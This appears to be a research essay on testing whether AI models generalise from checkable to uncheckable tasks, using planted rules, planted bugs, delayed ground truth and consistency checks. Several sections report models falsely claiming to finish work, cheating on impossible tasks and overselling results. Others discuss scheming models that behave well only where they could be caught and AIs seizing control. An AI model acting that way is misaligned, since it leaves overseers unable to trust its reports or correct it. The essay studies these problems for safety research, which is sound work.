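Experts can show that a model's answer is wrong, but not which rule led the model to it. To find out, researchers can choose a wrong rule in advance, train the model on data where that rule always agrees with the truth, and then test it on cases where the two conflict. Baines and colleagues' experiment with profit and the charter worked this way.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues used the idea to test probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a particular wrong rule when it mentioned Bob. In the arithmetic questions, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 45 + 32 = 87. In another set, he says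 a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. On those questions, the model's answers match the truth, so a probe could learn to predict either one. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt, where the model's answers differ from the truth.

Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one. The floor, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, scored 0.53. The ceiling, a probe trained on the truth with Alice in the prompt, scored 0.87.

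| Probe | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions | Score for spotting Bob's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Difference between the average true and false activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Difference in averages on pairs | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.90 |
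| PCA, trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.15 | Not reported |
| PCA, trained on all questions | 0.36 | Not reported |

The best probe recovered three-quarters of the gap on questions that were harder than its training questions and that the model had learned to answer wrongly. When training and testing both included questions of every difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%. CCS and PCA don't need labels, so they could also train on the hard questions, but this made them much worse.

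The last column comes from a method that detects anomalies rather than finding the right answer. It records the probes' outputs at every layer of the network on Alice's easy questions, and flags any new question where the pattern of outputs is unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions very well without being fitted on any of Bob's.

The results also depended on which layer was probed and how the questions were worded. Probes in the middle layers tended to track the truth, and probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the layer by a fixed rule that used only the kind of data the probe had trained on. When they varied the wording of the questions for one of the eight models, the average gap recovered fell from 0.63 to 0.41. CCS fell from 0.67 to roughly zero, but the best probe fell only from 0.87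 to 0.83.

The gap recovered can take extreme values when the floor and ceiling are close, as they were for two of the question sets. For questions about regional capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and the gap recovered ranged from −8.43 to −0.93 across the nine rows of the table. For questions about authors, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the gap recovered ranged from −23.80 to 5.38. Mallen and colleagues averaged the raw scores before calculating the ratio, so that these values would not dominate the average.

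The main weakness is that experimenters have to plant the rule, and the truth may be easier to recover when the rule is artificial than when it is natural. These models had learned the correct answers before a short round of fine-tuning taught them Bob's errors. A probe trained on correct labels scored 0.862 with Bob in the prompt and 0.867 with Alice, so information about the truth also remained in their activations. A model trained from the start to satisfy reviewers might have no such switch between truth and error, and a probe might then find much less information about the truth.

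### Planted flaws

The company doesn't know whether its million-line program is sound. But if an engineer copies the program and adds a fault to the copy, the copy is almost certainly worse. Leike calls this deliberate damage a "tamper". It gives researchers a pair of answers in which they know which is better, even when nobody can say how good either is.

Researchers could train a grader on flaws in short programs, then test whether it can pick out damaged copies of long ones. They could also add a fault to the model's own draft and check whether the model mentions it in its report to the customer. Both experiments test only whether the model notices a known fault, so nobody has to judge the rest of the work.

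For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers to put subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The programmers also checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. A version of GPT-4 trained to criticise such code caught many more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers, even though the reviewers typically spent about fifty minutes on each answer. The model also reported more bugs that didn't exist than the reviewers did.

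The researchers also ran the critic, which was trained on code, over ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless". Most of these examples had nothing to do with code. When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the example again with its comments, and in 24% of those cases they lowered the rating substantially. When a second person checked flawless examples without a critic, the figure was 6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group saw only examples the critic had flagged and might have been swayed by its comments.

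Several groups have since planted flaws in scientific papers, though to test existing AI reviewers rather than to train on easy flaws and test on hard ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), only one of seven planted errors, made-up data presented as official earthquake records, made much difference to the marks that AI graders gave a project.

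Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, have the most useful design for this purpose. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers and graded them as subtle, clear or blatant, which gives a scale of difficulty. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant one an equation whose units make no sense. Detection rates mostly rose with severity. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one found 81% in machine learning. Unlike Litvak, they also ran every system on undamaged copies to count false alarms, because a system could otherwise score well by complaining about everything.

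The main weakness is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Leike says it is quite difficult to make them natural, and McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot. Litvak's first set was too easy, and the models caught nearly everything. Researchers can produce far more flaws by having a model write them. *FLAWS* (2025) describes over 13,000 errors, written by two models, that each undermine a central claim of a paper. But a grader might learn to notice the editing instead of the error, so researchers should check whether a separate classifier can spot damaged copies from their style alone.

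### Truth that arrives later

Researchers could test a model on questions whose answers people will only learn later. The model could forecast events, predict which published findings will hold up when another laboratory repeats the study, or judge a mathematical proof that somebody later translates into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Researchers would train the model on questions that people can already settle, record its answers to open ones, and score those answers once the correct ones are known.

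Bowkis and colleagues propose a version that avoids the wait by testing an older model on research problems that people have solved since its training data was collected. Researchers could train copies of the model on different easy tasks and compare how well each copy did on the research problems. Using an older model makes more solved problems available, but we learn less from it about current models.

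This design comes closest to the real problem, because no supervisor could have known the answers when the questions were set. It also rules out memorised answers, if the cutoff is reliable and the model can't search the web. Zubeldia and colleagues also guarded against memorisation by using papers newer than every model they tested, although they planted the errors themselves.

The main weakness is that the settled questions aren't a random sample. Short-term forecasts resolve first, and scientists choose which studies to repeat. Mathematicians are more likely to translate a proof into Lean if they already believe it. A successful translation confirms the theorem but not necessarily the original proof, because the translator may have repaired a gap. If the translation stalls, the proof may still be correct.

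Chance also makes forecasts hard to evaluate. If a model correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70% chance, the number that happen will still typically differ from 70 by four or five. Telling a good forecaster from a slightly overconfident one takes hundreds of questions with known outcomes.

### Controlled pretraining

None of these designs shows whether training on easy tasks drew out what the model had already read about or helped it learn something new. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by pretraining two small models from scratch on the same text, but leaving the hard material out for one of them. For chemistry, they might replace everything above school level with an equal amount of text on other subjects. They would then train both models on the same school questions and give them the same college test.

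Suppose the test has four choices per question and the results look like this:

| | Has read college chemistry | Has not |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on school questions | 30% | 25% |
| After training on school questions | 60% | 35% |

The easy questions added 30 points for the model that had read the hard material and 10 for the model that had not. About 20 points of the gain therefore depended on that reading, which suggests elicitation. The other 10 points are the better guide to tasks nobody has written about, because they didn't depend on having read the hard material.

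Researchers have run this design in artificial settings. Kohli and colleagues, for example, trained looped models from scratch on invented facts and controlled which facts appeared in combination. Burns and colleagues' image experiment was a looser version, because the vision networks had never seen category labels. The version with ordinary text is a proposal. Models with public training data, such as OLMo and Pythia, are an easier substitute, since researchers can at least search that data.

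The main weakness is that the experiment would have to use a small model, because pretraining a leading model twice would be far too expensive. A small model may do badly on the college test whatever it has read, leaving no difference to measure. The filter will also miss some college chemistry in forum posts and news stories, and removing the rest may take away general practice in reasoning.

### One protocol, with numbers

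An experiment for the company could combine several of these designs. Each question would show a request and a program, and ask whether the program does what was requested. Hidden tests, or senior engineers with plenty of time, would determine the correct answers. Researchers would sort the questions into five difficulty levels by how often ordinary reviewers get them right, and set aside 1,000 questions at each level for testing.

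The training labels would come only from levels 1 and 2. At each level from 3 to 5, the researchers would measure:

- **Floor:** the base model with randomly labelled examples in its prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues found that such examples already close much of the gap, so this floor stops easy training from taking credit for showing the model the answer format.
- **Result:** the same model fine-tuned on, say, 2,000 correct labels from levels 1 and 2.
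- **Ceiling:** the same model fine-tuned on 2,000 correct labels from the level it is tested on, using different questions.

This layout has partial precedents. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes training one model on each of five difficulty levels and testing them all on an equal mix. But its main comparison averages over all five levels, so it can't show how performance changes with the distance between training and test difficulty. Kordi and colleagues did measure performance across that distance, but without a ceiling.

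Suppose the scores at level 3 are 60%, 75% and 80%. The gap recovered is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.75. To find its standard error, start with how much each score would vary by chance with a different sample of questions. The variance of a score p on n questions is p(1 − p)/n:

- floor: 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 = 0.00024
- result: 0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.00019
- ceiling: 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.00016

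Next comes how strongly the gap recovered responds to a small change in each score. For the result, this is 1/0.20 = 5. For the ceiling it is −0.15/0.20² = −3.75, and for the floor −0.05/0.20² = −1.25. If the three samples are independent,

variance = 5² × 0.00019 + 3.75² × 0.00016 + 1.25² × 0.00024 ≈ 0.0073

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 0.09, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.92. That is wide for an experiment with 1,000 questions per level.

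Giving all three models the same questions reduces the standard error, because an easy batch raises every score together. If the correlation between any two models' successes were 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 0.06. A narrow gap between the floor and the ceiling increases the standard error by much more. With scores of 76%, 79% and 80%, the gap recovered is still 0.75, but its standard error is 0.41, and reducing that to 0.09 would take about 23,000 questions. Researchers should therefore choose tasks where the ceiling is well above the floor, and check this in a pilot.

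These figures leave out differences between training runs, which can be large. If the trained model's score varied by three points from one random seed to the next, a single run would add an error of 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. Averaging ten runs would cut this to about 0.05.

Plotting the gap recovered against the difficulty gap gives the curve the company wants. Here is one invented example.

| Test level | Levels above training | Floor | Result | Ceiling | Gap recovered | Standard error |
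|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60% | 75% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2 | 55% | 65% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 55% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The drop from level 3 to level 4 is about twice its own standard error, so an experiment of this size could only just detect it. The drop from level 3 to level 5 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Controls

The easiest way to avoid contamination is to write new questions after the model's training cutoff. Where that isn't possible, researchers can change the names and numbers in old questions and see whether scores fall.

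The answer format should stay the same at every difficulty level. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports that models had more trouble transferring a procedure to a new representation than to harder problems in the same representation. If the long programs also came in a different layout, performance might fall mainly because of the layout.

Researchers could sort the same test questions into levels by reviewers' accuracy, by other models' success rates (with item response theory), and by a structural measure such as length. A curve that falls under every sorting is much stronger evidence than one that falls under only one. If it falls only when other models' success rates set the levels, the problem is probably the model's own ability rather than the limits of its supervisors.

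The hidden answers can also easily leak into the method. Canavan and colleagues barred their methods from using any information about the distractions or the balance of right and wrong answers in the training set, but they chose which layer to probe by its accuracy on the undisturbed version of one dataset. Researchers can limit such leaks by preregistering the experiment, which means publishing the levels, floor, ceiling, stopping rule and main comparison beforehand. Someone outside the team would hold the answers to levels 3 to 5 and mark one submission. Bowman and colleagues similarly aim for sandwiching methods that eventually work on the first attempt, without feedback from the experts.

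### Measuring honesty as well

The best questions for telling truthfulness from imitation are those the reviewers get wrong and the ceiling model gets right. A model that guessed on yes/no questions would be right about half the time, so a score well below half suggests that the model is following the reviewers or is misled by the same things that mislead them. Comparing the model with the floor model, which has had no training on reviewed work, would help to separate these two explanations. For this part, the easy labels should come from the reviewers, mistakes included, in some runs and from the hidden tests in others.

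The model should also write programs and report on them. Some of the tasks should be impossible, so that researchers can tell without reading the program that any claim to have finished one is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests of this kind, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Researchers could make even a very long task impossible by hiding two contradictory requirements in distant parts of the specification. They could then plot the rate of honest reports against difficulty, as with accuracy.

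### Which results would count for and against

The researchers should set the thresholds before they see results. They might call generalisation favourable if the lower end of the 95% interval for the gap recovered at level 5 is above 0.5, and the curve hardly falls between levels 3 and 5. Both conditions should hold for honest reports as well as accuracy, and under every way of sorting the questions. The case would be stronger if a small model that had never read the hard material showed the same pattern.

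The invented curve above, which falls from 0.75 to 0.25, would count against favourable generalisation. So would a flat accuracy curve alongside a falling honesty curve. The company should worry more about this second result, because its customers would receive programs that mostly worked and reports that left out the faults. A model that sided with the reviewers wherever they were wrong would also count against favourable generalisation, even if it did well on most hard questions.

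If the ceiling were barely above the floor, the result would not be evidence for or against generalisation. The model might be unable to do the task at all, or might do it equally well without any labels. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different questions.

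## Can results on checkable tasks support a forecast about uncheckable ones?

Every experiment of this kind runs out at the point where nobody can say what the right answer was. Suppose the company runs its experiment, and the gap recovered stays high at every level its senior engineers can mark. It then wants to sell a program that even they can't mark. To forecast that the program will be sound, it needs three premises:

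- The trend continues past the last level anyone marked.
- The unmarked programs resemble the marked ones in the respects that made the model succeed.
- The model behaves the same way whether or not anyone can check its work.

Better experiments can push the last marked level further out, but the company will still need these premises for whatever lies beyond it.

### Does the trend continue?

Suppose the gap recovered is 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 on tasks one, two and three levels harder than those in training. It might be falling by a tenth of its value at each level, or by a fixed 0.085. With a standard error of 0.09, nobody could tell which. Five levels further on, the gap recovered would be 0.43 in the first case and about 0.3 in the second.

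Performance could also hold steady and then collapse, as it did for the transformers that could add 15-digit numbers but not 20-digit ones. Kordi and colleagues sorted exam questions into ten bins, and someone who could grade only the first five would have missed most of the decline in the benefit of training on easy questions.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that successive generations of models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) gives an example from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November,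 did better still.

Earlier in 2025, alignment had seemed to be getting worse. Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well". A forecast based on that trend would have proved too pessimistic within a year, because developers found the bad behaviour and trained against it. They can't do that with behaviour they don't recognise as bad, and Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce.

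### Do the hard cases resemble the tested ones?

Peter Hase, who led the study of school and college questions, told Filan in the interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that he found the results promising for a model that is already competent at a task and only needs steering towards doing it properly. He contrasted this with a truly novel task, which there is no reason to think the model learned to do in pretraining. That case looks more like the ones in older research, where neural networks often failed to combine known skills in new ways.

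In Hase's study, trivially simple questions gave perhaps half the benefit of ordinary easy ones. Hase interprets this to mean that examples prompt the model partly to be truthful and partly to do a subject such as biology. Neither prompt would help much if the model knew no biology.

Values may also generalise differently from skills. Predicting text rewards a model for knowing biology, but Hase thought it less clear that training rewards it as much for learning human values and acting on them. He said experiments on values could turn out worse than his and wanted researchers to run them, though they would still need "a setting where we can check".

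Sometimes the untested cases differ from the tested ones in being dangerous. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely test whether an AI would turn down a real opportunity to seize control, because if it didn't, they might not get another try. As AIs become more capable, more situations offer such opportunities, so fewer are safe to use as tests.

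People do make confident forecasts about situations they haven't observed. Carlsmith is quite sure that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. An AI also needs to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one. But we have long experience of how friends behave, and Carlsmith thinks that making similarly confident forecasts about AI would take a mature science of how models generalise.

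Results on checkable tasks better support a forecast about uncheckable ones when the tests are varied. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten problems in small models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The study is good evidence that such methods can generalise modestly, to new tests and somewhat larger models, but all ten problems were chosen partly because they can be measured.

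### Does the model behave alike when nobody can check?

Leike objects to a "leap of faith" on generalisation in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, mainly because we should expect a superhuman model to understand when people are trusting it on work they can't evaluate. If it had aims of its own, that would be a natural moment to turn on them. Its good record would be no reassurance, because a model waiting for such a moment would behave well wherever people could catch it. Carlsmith points out that few scientists have to worry that the thing they study is trying to mislead them.

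The premise can also fail without the model planning it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The two models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. The essay attributes this behaviour to training that rewarded work for looking finished, rather than to deliberate sabotage.

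Opus 4.5 did very well in the audits Leike described, so good conduct there evidently didn't guarantee good conduct on this kind of work. But this evidence is mostly the impressions of one user, who was pushing the models to their limits. The tasks that were hard to check were often also hard to do, and the essay can't separate the effects of the two difficulties.

Anthropic has looked at a related question, whether models behave well because they notice they are being tested. According to Leike, the company found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. When the company removed that data, the final model was less aware of tests and also misbehaved less. Leike's best guess is that this awareness explains only a small part of the recent improvement in behaviour. That's encouraging, but even a model that can't detect tests could pick up on signs that nobody will check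 its work, such as when it writes a million lines of code.

The company can partly protect itself by choosing which programs to check only after the model has delivered them all, so that the model can't behave well only on the programs that will be checked. This works as long as the company could check any program it chose, however expensive the check, so it doesn't help with programs that nobody could check.

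### Using generalisation without the leap

Leike thinks learning from weak supervision is useful even for people who won't trust a model to generalise from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. One use is to make scarce labels go further. Suppose experts with AI assistants spend months marking fifty very long programs. A company could train a strong model to predict their marks, then have it mark thousands of similar programs. The company would still be relying on generalisation, but only to more programs of the same kind, and the experts could check the model's marks by marking a few more programs themselves. Leike also suggests having people judge some debates between AIs and training a strong model on those judgments to judge the rest.

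A reward model trained on ordinary human labels could also be used to cross-check a model trained through oversight. Or a company could do the reverse, using the reward model to train its model and then having that model help people look for faults in its own work. Leike noted that his team hadn't yet studied how reliable this kind of reward model remains when another model trains against it.

He would add as many other consistency checks as possible:

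- Does the model give the same answer when people ask the question differently, in conversations that can't share information?
- Does its verdict on a whole program fit its verdicts on the parts?
- Do its answers fit its own explanations and criticisms?
- Do they obey the rules of logic and probability?
- Do they match what researchers can read from its internal workings?

Leike argues that a model that passed every check would either be telling the truth or be "an incredibly consistent liar". Lying consistently gets harder with each check, so developers would need enough checks that even their best model could not do it. If six independent checks each had an even chance of exposing a lie, only one lie in 64 would pass all six.

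A model's answers can be consistent but wrong even when it isn't lying. It might sincerely believe something false or, like the human simulator in the diamond example, report what a person would believe. The checks are also unlikely to be independent when the same model, or a copy of it, does the explaining, criticising and cross-examining. They seem better suited to finding particular lies than to showing that a model is honest.

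### When the uncheckable task is judging safety

Bowkis and colleagues consider a case where a bad forecast could be catastrophic. AI companies hope to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next model safe. At the end of that research, somebody has to estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment, and argue that it could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming themselves.

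Much of the research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some of these are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists abandoned the idea because experiments eventually contradicted it. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, people might discover the error only after they have released a misaligned model.

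An overall assessment requires researchers to make many judgements, including how well an honesty test predicts real conduct, whether their experiments cover enough situations, and how much the results depend on one another. Dependence matters because otherwise sound papers can all reach the wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And they can produce far more research than anyone has time to review.

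Training on easier tasks might produce agents that get these judgements right. In the paper's example, an agent learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This could teach it a lot about what drives models' behaviour, which might make it good at designing new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the wrong thing.

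Some people hope that training on enough checkable tasks will also teach models to do fuzzy ones, and models do already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers could have trained writing directly, because people can reliably judge most of it. For the hard judgements, they think developers need either a theory good enough to predict how training will generalise or a better way of marking the judgements. They worry less about the move from training to real use, because developers can keep training on data from real use, though this helps only if developers can mark that data.

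People who know that AI research contains hidden mistakes will presumably trust it less, in which case the main harm would be slow progress rather than false confidence. But they would have to decide how much less to trust it, and that judgement is also hard to check.

Leike had already given a more hopeful account in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that researchers only need a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. They can read the model's work because it is in their own field. They can also measure progress on many parts of the problem, and a model with poor judgement can compensate by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. But he says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year.

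A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* objects that fuzzy judgement isn't a separate stage that people can check. An agent writing code makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention. Human scientists correct errors partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones, so repeating an experiment may only repeat the mistake. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their agents only failures that benchmarks can measure. This is sensible, but people still have to decide what the benchmark results imply about the next model.

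Bowkis and colleagues show how a mistaken assessment could survive careful review, but they don't estimate how likely this is.

### Advancing in small steps

It might be safer for the company to move to larger programs in small steps than all at once. It could pay experts to check a few programs at each size, and fix any problems they found before going on. Lee and colleagues' transformers learned to add longer numbers in small steps like these. Bowkis and colleagues' paper describes a similar plan for automated research, in which each generation of agents helps to establish that the next is safe. The hope is that the gap between generations is always small enough for this to work.

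Small losses compound over several steps. A model that keeps 90% of its performance at each of five steps ends with 59% of its original performance (0.9⁵). To end with 90%, it would have to keep about 98% at each step.

The result is very different if the company corrects earlier errors. Suppose that after each step it finds and fixes half of all current faults, including those left over from before.

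| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| Half of all errors fixed at each step | 95% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 91% |

With correction, performance levels off at about 91% however many steps follow. But this assumes the experts are equally good at finding every kind of error. Errors of any kind they always miss will keep building up, as in the top row.

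Spot checks also have to be fairly large. If a model fails on 6% of tasks, a check of 50 tasks still has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. Losing 6% at each of five steps would leave 73%. To be as sure of catching a failure rate of 1%, the experts would have to check about 300 tasks at every step.

Nobody knows how far the steps would have to go. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike made a rough educated guess that the superhuman models his team wanted to align would need less than 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of human-level ones. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and because checking is easier than doing, another factor of 10 to 100 might be covered. That would leave a factor of 10 to 100 for scalable oversight and other methods. He put superintelligence more than 10 billion times beyond human level.

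Short steps help only if problems appear gradually. Soares expects ability to pull ahead of good behaviour suddenly, and a smooth record before then would give no warning. Charlie Griffin's note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) also suggests that people's forecasts may depend on continuity between models. One commenter replied that progress so far has been fast but very continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often. But that describes progress in ability, and Soares claims that good behaviour won't keep up with it.

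Griffin's larger worry is that there may be no safe way to take the last steps in alignment. A developer training an AI to make money could start with a pretend trading account, move on to a real one, and then let it run a company. Failures do more damage at each stage, but the developer can learn from them. A developer who released a misaligned superintelligence would not be able to correct it afterwards.

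Eventually, the company will also reach programs that its experts can't check, however much it spends. From then on, each new model has to be checked by a model that passed the previous step, and any mistake the two share will go unnoticed. Carlsmith counts each new leap as another try with no room for mistakes. He also thinks a successful first leap would be real evidence for the method and would provide a capable and trustworthy AI to help with the next one.

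### What would change people's minds?

The headline results in Hase and colleagues' study were high, although most were very uncertain. On an optimistic reading, a little reliable supervision may be enough if large models already know most of what people will want from them. Hase drew a more limited conclusion in the interview with Filan. He wants to know how effective the available supervision is, so that people can decide whether, say, 60% is good enough to let a model do things nobody has checked.

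Cautious readers accept those results but doubt that college exams resemble the tasks that matter. There would be less reason for optimism if training on easy tasks stopped helping whenever researchers kept the hard material out of pretraining, or if models stayed accurate as their work got harder to check but reported their faults less often.

Another high score on checkable tasks would not reassure the cautious side, because they already expect high scores there. Successful predictions would be better evidence. Researchers could publish forecasts of where the next model will succeed and fail before checking its results. A series of correct forecasts, including forecasts of failure, would suggest that somebody understood how the training generalised.

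Researchers could also test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody can check its work by giving it impossible tasks, with contradictory requirements hidden in a huge specification. If the model reported on these as honestly as on plainly checkable tasks, that would support the premise that models behave the same whether or not they think people can check. The support would be weaker if the model had learned to expect such tests.

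Redwood Research's essay makes a forecast that people can test now. It gives a 70% chance that the overselling and cheating it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks of similar difficulty for the models of the time. It also predicts that similar behaviour will very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it. If the behaviour disappeared there too, the case for caution would lose one of its better pieces of evidence.

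Weak support for an optimistic forecast isn't support for a pessimistic one. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the case for AI probably killing everyone is much weaker than its proponents claim. According to the essay, that case starts from our inability to predict what AIs will do once they are far more powerful than they were in training. But this inability doesn't by itself justify confidence that the outcome will be disastrous.
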